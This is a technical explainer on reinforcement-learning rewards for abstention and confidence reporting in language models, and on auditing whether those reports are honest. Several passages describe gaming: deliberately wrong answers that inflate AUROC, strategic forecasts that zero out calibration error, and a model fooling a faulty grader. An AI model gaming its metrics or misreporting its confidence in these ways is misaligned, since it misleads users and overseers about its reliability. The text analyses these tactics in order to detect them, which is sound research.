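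With groups of two responses, the size of the penalty has no effect, because any two different scores become advantages of +1 and −1. An abstention gets −1 when the other response is a right answer and +1 when it is a wrong one. If answers have a probability p of being right, the abstention's average advantage in these pairs is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is positive exactly when p is below one half. A designer who chose L = 9 to get a threshold of 0.9 would therefore train the model towards a threshold of 0.5. In larger groups the size of the penalty has some effect, which depends on how many groups contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

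### One penalty per model

This problem matters less when the intended threshold is 0.5. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with standard GRPO on factual questions that came with retrieved documents. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −1. Training cut the share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share of right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

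When abstentions earned the same score as errors, the model gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones, and hardly ever abstained. Under that reward, every response in a group of only abstentions and wrong answers gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group about when to abstain.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving −0.5 or 0.5 points for abstaining, which changes the threshold to 0.25 or 0.75. The models abstained on 15% of questions at a threshold of 0.25, 24% at 0.5 and 34% at 0.75. So the division didn't entirely remove the effect of the reward, probably because some groups contained all three outcomes. They conclude that 0 points is the best reward for abstaining, but the measure they use to compare the models also gives abstentions 0 points. If abstentions earn 0.5 points, the model trained with that reward scores 0.52 per question and the model trained with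 0 points scores 0.49.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each of several penalties. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3.5-4B gave these results:

| L in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

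In an experiment on logic puzzles using Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, large penalties made training less predictable. At L = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% early in training and later fell to about 10%. At L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Further training can't move a model out of that state, because every response in every group gets the same score.

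### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and users may want to set their own threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model to follow any threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each training example, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and applied the matching penalty for errors.

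The trained model's behaviour hardly depended on the stated threshold. It abstained too often at t = 0, where a wrong guess is not penalized, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues suggest that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

Mohamadi and colleagues found a weak response when they trained one model on MATH with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They think the model partly learned a simpler policy. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its expected score depends only on the average penalty, which was 3.6. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one that saw all five. (In Wu and colleagues' experiment the average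 penalty was infinite in theory, because thresholds just below 1 have enormous penalties.)

Another possible explanation is that a small model lacks the capacity to learn the best behaviour for every penalty at once, and so specialises in one. He and colleagues attribute this view to Mohamadi and colleagues, who also use capacity to explain why their separate single-penalty models outperformed a model trained to state its confidence. The model that states its confidence has to estimate exact probabilities, while a single-penalty model only has to learn whether the probability is above or below one threshold.

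He et al. argue that the training method was at fault. They repeated the experiment of Wu et al. and counted how many different scores each group of eight responses contained. Groups with three different scores were rare and became rarer, while groups with only one score eventually dominated. Most of the remaining groups contained two scores, so the division removed the effect of the penalty's size.

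Removing the division exposes a second problem. The penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, so a few examples with high thresholds can dominate the updates. He and colleagues therefore multiplied all three scores by (1 − t)ᵇ. This doesn't change when the model should abstain, but a larger b shrinks the scores at high thresholds. They compared several values of b:

| b | Right answer at t = 0.9 | Error at t = 0.9 | Effect of the stated threshold on abstention |
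|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −9 | Appeared early, with sharp fluctuations |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −2.8 | Appeared late in training |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | Almost none |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 1, falling to 0.1 | −9, rising to −0.9 | Appeared about halfway and persisted |

They chose the rising schedule and named the method RLEC. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the effect of the threshold almost disappeared. Keeping the division and doubling the group size to 16 did not solve the problem either.

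These results show that a small model has enough capacity to respond to many thresholds. He and colleagues didn't test whether it does as well at each threshold as a model trained for that threshold alone. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between values of b could be due to chance.

RLEC gave fairly fine control over how often the model abstained. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, abstention rose steadily as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, even between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. But at a threshold of 0.9, average accuracy on answered questions was about 9 percentage points below the accuracy requested. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the model could answer fewer than 5% of the questions correctly and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

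### Overconfidence about random outcomes

GRPO's division can also distort stated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". A very simple model chose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category, and its reward was the log score, which is strictly proper. Under GRPO, the model learned to report 99% for every category where the probability of "yes" was above one half, and 1% for every category where it was below one half.

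They then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast the results of real experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of a gene. The model had to give the probability that the reduction would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The table compares calibration errors under GRPO and three algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group, and PPO subtracts a prediction made by a second network, the critic.

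| Algorithm | Simulated questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four had nearly the same accuracy when forecasts above 50% counted as "yes", so a designer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

The cause is easiest to see with the Brier score and a group of two reports. Suppose the right probability is 70%, and the model reports 70% once and 80% once. If the event happens, the report of 80% scores 0.05 more than the other. If it doesn't, the report of 80% scores 0.15 less. On average it scores

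0.7 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.15 = −0.01

relative to the honest report, so the honest report is better. After the division, however, the report of 80% has an advantage of +1 whenever the event happens and −1 whenever it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and training makes the model more overconfident.

Larger groups behave the same way once their reports are close together. Over a short range, a smooth score is nearly a straight line, which slopes upwards if the event happens and downwards if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two lines equally steep. If p is the right probability, raising the report then changes the average advantage at a rate proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The absolute gap, which is an improper score, creates the same incentive to report certainty about anything more likely than not.

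Bereket and Leskovec attribute the bias to differences in how much the scores vary. When most of a model's reports are above 50%, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. They trained only on the log score, but calculated a similar bias for the Brier score. The bias can also affect a model's confidence in its own answers, because responses in the same group often give the same answer and are then all right or all wrong.

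### How weak the incentive is near the truth

Even without this bias, a proper score rewards a model very little for correcting a small error in its confidence. Under both the Brier score and RLCR, a confidence that is off by 0.05 lowers the average score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Under RLCR, raising the chance of being right from 60% to 61% adds 0.0121, almost five times as much as correcting that error.

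Random variation also hides the penalty for a small misstatement. Suppose a model believes its answer is 60% likely to be right but states 65%. Compared with stating 60%, it gains 0.0375 when the answer is right and loses 0.0625 when it is wrong. On average it loses 0.0025, about a twentieth of the standard deviation of these changes. It takes about 1,500 graded answers for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 100 when the stated confidence is off by 20 percentage points.

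A small unintended reward can therefore shift a model's reports. Suppose a grader that also rates style slightly prefers confident answers, and this adds 0.1r to the reward when the stated confidence is r. The model then maximises

0.1r − (r − p)²,

so its best report is p + 0.05. A bonus of at most a tenth of a point makes every confidence 5 percentage points too high, apart from those already near 100%. Because the penalty is so flat near the truth, a designer should check every other part of the reward for a dependence on the stated confidence.

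### A trained policy or a filter

A designer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. They trained four reinforcement learning variants, each with three random seeds, and none divided by the standard deviation. One variant trained the model on each question at three stated thresholds and used the stated threshold in the reward.

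The simplest alternative was a filter like Moon's. A program applied the threshold to the original model's judgement of its own answer, after the researchers calibrated that judgement on 500 graded answers. They also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 graded answers to predict which were right, and calibrated it in the same way.

The table gives averages over thresholds t of 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of factual questions. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. The last column in each half gives the share of shown answers that were wrong.

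| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Reinforcement learning, three thresholds | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | 0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |

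On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show whether any variant was better than another. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the model in the table answered only 2.0 percentage points fewer questions. A model trained on the same prompts, but with the threshold in its reward fixed at 0.75, answered 2.2 points fewer. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold therefore had no clear effect on how much the model changed its answering rate when that threshold rose.

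Subtracting the group average can also remove the threshold from the training signal. With these scores, if every response in a group is an answer, raising t lowers all their scores by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that mix answers and abstentions. He and colleagues used the same scores at b = 1, and there too the stated threshold had almost no effect on abstention. Terven and colleagues do not claim that this caused their inconclusive results.

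The comparison doesn't show that filters are generally better than training the model. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, while the selector was trained on 2,000. In addition, the automatic grader accepted only exact matches to a list of answers. When a reviewer checked a sample chosen to include many disputed cases, 40 of the 62 responses marked wrong were right. Correcting these labels in the test results hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, but the same grader had also supplied the rewards and labels for training.

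### Choices for the designer

The safest default is to omit the division, or to use RLOO or PPO. He and colleagues cite other work in which the division made training more stable or efficient, but when they compared the two options using right-or-wrong grading, accuracy was 58.5% with the division and 58.2% without it. If the advantages need rescaling, the designer can divide them all by one fixed number, which preserves their relative sizes. Early in training, the designer can also check whether the model still has anything to learn from by counting how many groups contain one, two or three different scores, as He and colleagues did.

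Rewards also need limits. Multiplying the abstention scores by 1 − t keeps every penalty below 1 but weakens the signal at high thresholds, so a designer may want to introduce the scaling gradually. Bereket and Leskovec limited reports to between 1% and 99% for the log score, which caps the loss at about 4.6.

A designer who trains on random thresholds should keep them away from 1. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, the average penalty is about 1.6. Extending the range to 0.99 raises it to about 3.7. The training groups also need to include both answers and abstentions. If the model almost never abstains at first, training it beforehand on examples of appropriate abstention can help, much as examples of low confidence helped before RLCR.

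When their first method failed, Wu and colleagues avoided random thresholds by having the model state a confidence. They trained it with PPO on RLCR's reward, under which each response counts towards every threshold at once. On AIME 2024 problems, this model had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.22 for a model trained with PPO on right-or-wrong grading.

Whether it is better for a model to state its confidence or to decide directly whether to abstain depends on the threshold and the model. On MATH with L = 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' specialised model scored about 0.35 points per question, while a model trained with an RLCR-style reward scored 0.17 when a program applied the threshold to its confidence. At L = 0 the two scored almost the same. He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. RLCR had the higher average score with a 4-billion-parameter model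 (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC did with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236). Their RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a program could not distinguish between thresholds more finely than that.

A separate calibrator can take less time to train, and it leaves the answers unchanged. Terven and colleagues' three selector runs took under 2 hours in total, while their twelve reinforcement learning runs took almost 24. If the designer already uses PPO, its critic can serve as a calibrator without extra training. Wu and colleagues found that the critic had a lower calibration error than stated confidence on hard mathematics problems (0.06 against 0.18), but a higher one on SimpleQA's factual questions (0.67 against 0.46), which were unlike the critic's training data. Terven and colleagues' selector, calibrated on TriviaQA, had a similar weakness. On NQ-Open,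 it scored worse than a policy of abstaining on every question. A designer who expects new kinds of questions should therefore recalibrate on graded examples of them.

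## How to check that the trained model's reports are honest

A high score at the end of training does not show that a model's reports are honest. Training may have led to a different policy from the one the score rewards, as can happen with GRPO, or the model may have learned to predict a faulty grader. A designer therefore has to test the finished model. The usual test is calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model can still leave out much of what it knows.

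### Calibration and refinement

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. If it states 60% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier loss is 0.24. Another model gives the same answers but states 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and it is right that often on each half. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its average loss is

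0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15.

To see where the difference comes from, sort the answers into groups by stated confidence. Let w be a group's share of the answers, r its stated confidence and a its accuracy. Within a group, the formula for the expected Brier loss holds with a in place of the belief, so the average loss over all groups is

Σ w(r − a)² + Σ w a(1 − a).

The first sum is the *calibration* loss. The second is the *refinement* loss, which is low when the confidences separate answers that are nearly always right from answers that are nearly always wrong. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, trace this split to work published between 1963 and 1983, and show that every proper score has one like it. The table adds an overconfident model that states 95% and 45% where it should state 90% and 30%:

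| Stated confidence | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% or 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 95% or 45% | 0.0125 | 0.15 | 0.1625 |

The overconfident model is the only miscalibrated one, but it is more useful than the model that always states 60%. A program can correct its reports by changing 95% to 90% and 45% to 30%, but no conversion can add information to a report that is always 60%.

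As with a constant forecast of rain, always stating 60% is honest only if the model can't tell the two halves of the test apart. The Brier loss alone doesn't show whether it can, so an audit also needs evidence about what information the model has.

Calibration still matters to users. Foster and Hart show that when a user's payoffs are bounded, the calibration loss under the matching proper score equals what the user loses by taking the forecasts at face value instead of replacing each one with how often the event actually happened when that forecast was given. They also prove that if the Brier calibration loss shrinks to zero, so does the calibration loss under every other bounded proper score.

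Comparisons of refinement don't carry over in this way. Suppose two calibrated models are each right half the time. Model A states 80% on half the questions and 20% on the rest. Model B states 100% on 16% of the questions, 0% on another 16% and 50% on the remainder. Model A has the lower Brier loss (0.16 against 0.17), but Model B has the lower log loss (0.47 against 0.50). Which model is better for a user depends on the user's abstention threshold. At 0.6, Model A earns 0.25 points per question and Model B earns 0.16. At 0.9, Model A should never answer, while Model B still earns 0.16.

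### What the common measures would reward

A measure that is harmless as a description can do damage as a target, whether a designer trains on it directly or uses it to choose between models. These are the policies that would do best under each one:

| Measure | Best policy if nothing else counted |
|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Answers sure to be wrong, with 0% confidence |
| AUROC | Confidences in the right order, with deliberate errors on hard questions |
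| Area under the risk-coverage curve | The best answers, in the right order, with any numbers attached |
| Hallucination rate | Abstain on everything |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | Answer when the chance of being right is above 50% |
| RLCR's reward | The best answer with an honest confidence |

The calibration error in earlier tables is *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For the same set of answers, it tends to be lower when the reported confidences bunch together, because small groups show large gaps by chance. If a model's honest confidences are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, its measured error on 1,000 questions with ten groups would be about 0.03 on average, although its true error is zero. If it stated 50% every time, the measured error would be about 0.01. On a test of 100 questions,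 the honest model's measured error would be about 0.10.

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, find that this bias is most sensitive to the size of the test when the model is well calibrated, which makes calibration errors from tests of different sizes hard to compare. They also show that the measure can be zero even when most of the reported distribution is wrong, because it checks only the top answer. A model that rightly gives 1931 a 60% chance gets the same result whether it puts the other 40% on 1932 or on 1850.

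High accuracy can hide the problem further. Müller and colleagues compared two sets of confidences from their experiments. One set rose clearly with the chance of being right. The other had no meaningful relationship with it, yet had a lower calibration error. If a model is right 95% of the time and nearly always states about 95%, its calibration error is close to zero whether or not it can detect its mistakes.

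*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is labeled "ranking" in the earlier tables. It is 0.5 for the model that always states 60% and 0.81 for the one that states 90% or 30%. It would still be 0.81 if the second model stated 99% instead of 90% and 98% instead of 30%, because AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities.

A model can also raise its AUROC by making mistakes on purpose. Suppose the model that states 90% or 30% starts giving nonsense answers with 0% confidence on the harder half of the test. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, but its AUROC rises to 0.95, its Brier loss falls from 0.15 to 0.045, and its calibration error stays at zero. RLCR's reward falls from 0.45 to 0.405 because it also depends on accuracy.

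The *risk-coverage curve* shows the error rate when a program keeps only the most confident answers. For the model that states 90% or 30%, the error rate is 10% when the program keeps up to half of the answers, 30% when it keeps three-quarters and 40% when it keeps them all. The nonsense answers would raise the error rate for the full set to 55%, so scoring the model on the area under the whole curve discourages them. The curve depends on how the confidences rank the answers, not on their values, so it is suitable when a program will set its cut-off from graded examples, but not when people will read the confidences. A single point on the curve is a worse target, because a model can reach a low error rate by answering only one easy question.

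### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Measures of "hallucination" can reward a model for abstaining. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The denominator includes abstentions and partial answers. Compared with abstaining, a wrong answer adds one to the numerator and a right answer subtracts one from the denominator, so answering never lowers the rate. A model that abstains on every question scores a perfect 0%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the related point that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

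The rate can rise when a model improves. A model that gives 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to 15 of the questions it skipped, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate rises to 80%.

In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 44, on the firm's combined index, which is now called the net score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* and designed the index to penalise wrong guesses relative to abstentions. The index amounts to right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100 and is the abstention score with L = 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

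In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most net scores. On the revised test, around the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm's figures for Fable 5.1 and Carbon imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

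| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 0 | At L = 1 | At L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 11% | 59 | 54 | 44 |

With the same answers, Carbon scores better than Fable 5.1 at any penalty above about half a point per error. Someone who can check answers easily might prefer Fable 5.1, but otherwise they should prefer Carbon.

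A developer can lower the hallucination rate without lowering accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had done this, cutting the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. By November, only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy on the test than OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

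These figures describe whether a model answers or abstains at one implied threshold. They don't test whether a stated confidence is honest.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

If calibration error can reward misreporting, a designer might look for a calibration measure that doesn't. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the right probabilities gets the best expected result, or close to it, by reporting them.

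A simple weather example illustrates the problem. Suppose a three-day pattern repeats, with a 50% chance of rain on the first day, no rain on the second and certain rain on the third. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many cycles, rain will follow the 50% forecasts slightly more or less than half the time by chance, so the honest forecaster will have a small calibration error.

A strategic forecaster can avoid even that. If the first day is wet, the forecaster says 50% for the second day, despite knowing it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% for the third day, despite knowing it will be wet. Each cycle then has two forecasts of 50%, and it rains on exactly one of those two days, so the calibration error is zero. The trick is still visible in the Brier loss, which doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 per cycle.

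Haghtalab and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in every standard calibration measure they examined. Proper scores are truthful, but they don't approach zero for an honest forecaster of random events, so they don't measure calibration alone. Haghtalab and colleagues' own measure scores a random half of the forecasts. Forecasters don't know which earlier errors will count, so they gain little by trying to cancel them out, and honest forecasting scores within a constant factor of the best possible result. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that random selection doesn't always make a measure truthful. U-calibration, a measure meant to protect anyone who acts on the forecasts, also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

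The weather trick requires the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast. A model that answers separate test questions can't do this, although an agent that gets feedback during a long task could. When all the forecasts come before all the outcomes, perfect truthfulness is possible. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, construct the first such measure:

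1. Draw a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and those above it.
2. In each group, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

The measure is truthful because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the forecasts group them. Its expected value is this total plus a penalty for bias, which is zero for honest forecasts. Ordinary measures divide each group's error by the group's size, so a forecaster can reduce the effect of chance by merging groups.

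The two models with 60% accuracy show the difference. On 100 questions drawn at random, half of them from each type on average, these are the expected results:

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Hartline and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.039 | 0.0024 |
| 90% or 30% | 0.043 | 0.0015 |

The constant report scores slightly better than the informative one on ordinary calibration error, but worse on the truthful measure. For calibrated models, the truthful measure's expected value is the Brier loss divided by the number of questions. The informative report's advantage therefore shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the truthful measure can't replace a proper score.

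The measure is also no longer truthful if the model chooses which answer to attach its confidence to. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show why. If the chosen answer has probability q of being right, the unavoidable part of the error is proportional to q(1 − q), which a model can reduce by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong. They add a small term for wrong answers, which changes this to

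q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q².

This falls steadily as q rises, so the model does best by choosing its most likely answer. RLCR makes the same fix by giving a point for a correct answer.

Lu and colleagues also compared image classifiers, sorting the predictions into either 5 or 2,000 groups. With ordinary calibration error, better predictors looked better calibrated under one choice and worse calibrated under the other. Truthful measures gave the same trend under both choices.

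### Scoring the model on fresh questions

An audit can start with questions the model did not see in training, preferably about events after its training data ends. Otherwise, high confidence may only show that the model memorised the answer. RLCR's formula is a sensible main score because it covers both the answer and the confidence. People should also check a sample of the grader's verdicts, since a persuasive model can fool a faulty grader and so appear well calibrated.

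The designer can then compare the model's score with the scores of two alternatives. The first gives the same answers but always states the model's average accuracy as its confidence. If the model barely beats this alternative, the model's confidences contain little information about which answers are right. The second passes the model's confidences through a conversion fitted on separate graded answers. If the conversion improves the score a lot, the model is miscalibrated.

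Gruber and Buettner recommend measuring this improvement with a proper score instead of a calibration error. If the conversion never maps two different confidences to the same value, it leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so any change in the Brier loss comes from calibration. For example, correcting the overconfident model from 95% and 45% to 90% and 30% lowers its Brier loss by 0.0125, which was all of its calibration loss. In their experiments, common calibration estimates often misstated the effect of a conversion, especially on small test sets, while the estimate based on the Brier score stayed stable.

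If the designer also reports a calibration error, a simulation can show how much error chance alone would produce. A program draws an outcome for each question using the model's stated confidence as the probability, computes the calibration error, and repeats this many times. An error within the usual range of these results is no evidence of miscalibration.

### Sweeping the threshold

Next, the designer can ask the same questions at several stated thresholds and apply Moon's consistency check. The model's choices should also match its stated confidence, so a model that states 80% confidence should answer at a threshold of 0.7 and abstain at 0.9.

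A stricter check is to measure accuracy on the questions a model answers at one threshold but not at a higher one. If it answers a question at 0.5 but not at 0.7, its answer should have a 50% to 70% chance of being right. Suppose it answers 700 questions at 0.5 and gets 560 right, then answers 500 of them at 0.7 and gets 450 right. Of the 200 answers it dropped, 110 (55%) were right, so the group as a whole passes. If 170 (85%) had been right, the model would have been abstaining too much at 0.7.

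A model clearly fails if its accuracy is below the threshold, as the four leading models in the open-rubric test did at the higher penalties. Accuracy above the threshold is not enough to pass, because answers the model is certain of can raise the average enough to make up for 50/50 guesses on which it should have abstained.

### Repeated samples and bets

Another way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and measure how often it gives each answer. Müller and colleagues compared this frequency, taken over ten answers to each question, with the model's stated confidence. The comparison favoured frequency, which tracked correctness on both multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, while stated confidences clustered on a few high values. Reasoning models' stated confidences were slightly more informative, especially those of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on hard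 science questions.

If a model states 95% for an answer it gives in only four of ten attempts at a question, the designer should investigate. The stated confidences can also contradict each other. If the model states 80% for 1931 in one attempt and 80% for 1932 in another, the reports can't both match a single belief.

How often a model gives an answer is only an indirect measure of its belief in that answer. A model with a wrong idea may repeat it every time. Training on RLCR can also stop frequency from tracking belief, because a model that is 60% sure of its top answer scores best by giving that answer on every attempt and stating 60%. The stated confidence would be honest even though the frequency would be 100%. Sampling from the model as it was before this training avoids that problem, though the earlier model may have known different things.

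The designer can use bets to test whether the model's stated confidence matches its choices. The model chooses between one point if its answer is right and a lottery that gives one point with a known chance, such as 70%. If it assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right, it should choose the 70% lottery but bet on its answer when the lottery offers only 50%. By varying the lottery's chance, the designer can find where the model switches from one option to the other and compare that point with its stated confidence.

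A mismatch between the model's stated confidence and its bets doesn't prove that the confidence is dishonest. The points exist only in the prompt, so the model may not try to maximize them. GPT-5 mini kept answering many questions even when Zong and colleagues offered more points for abstaining than for a correct answer. As a control, the designer can tell the model the chance that its answer is right and offer the same bets. If it still chooses badly, the problem is how it handles bets.

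### New kinds of questions

The audit should then test the model outside its training domain and show results for each subject separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on both law and chemistry questions, but is right 50% of the time in law and 90% in chemistry. With equal numbers of each, it looks perfectly calibrated overall.

The new questions should include harder reasoning, obscure facts and questions with no answer. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other tests. Müller and colleagues found that the probabilities models gave to multiple-choice options were fairly reliable for recalling facts but overconfident on problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

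### Does an accurate confidence report an internal state?

A model could pass all these tests without examining its own knowledge. It might have learned that questions about minor historical figures are hard and questions about capital cities are easy, and set its confidence accordingly. A proper score depends only on the report and the outcome, so it can't distinguish such a report from one based on an internal signal of whether the model knows the answer.

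One way to check is to train a separate predictor that sees only the question and the answer. If it predicts correctness as well as the model's stated confidence does, the stated confidence gives no evidence that the model has special access to its own internal information. Damani and colleagues' classifier allows a rough version of this comparison. It ranked answers better than RLCR's stated confidences did in mathematics but slightly worse on HotpotQA. RLCR's small lead on HotpotQA could come from better training for the same task rather than from the model using internal information.

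Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. If the probe predicts this better than the model's stated confidence does, the internal activity contains information that the report leaves out. This doesn't yet make the report dishonest in the sense of scoring theory, where a belief depends on information the model can act on. The probe has learned from graded examples how to use the information, but the model may not have learned to use it. Further training on a proper score could show whether the model can use it too. If it can, its stated confidence should become as accurate as the probe's predictions.

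A model's internal signals are not always more truthful than its words. In 2025, Epstein and colleagues found that the probabilities GPT-4o mini gave to possible answers produced intervals with better coverage than the intervals it stated. But Müller and colleagues also tested a method that asks a model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it gives to "true". In several models, this probability was nearly always close to 100% and had no meaningful relationship with correctness.

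Training seems to be part of the reason. Müller and colleagues found that after models were trained to follow instructions, they put nearly all their probability on one option, much more than before. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same effect, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread their probability more widely and were better calibrated. A designer who finds that a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities may therefore have found only that training made both overconfident.

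A model can state accurate confidence by following a rule about which topics are hard. That may be good enough for familiar kinds of questions, but the rule can stop working when the questions change. A designer could test whether the model relies only on such a rule by inventing facts about many fictional people, training the model on a random half of them, and asking about all of them. The questions would look alike, so a predictor given only the questions could not identify which facts the model had learned. If the confidence the model states before attempting an answer is higher for the facts it learned, that confidence must depend on something inside the model.
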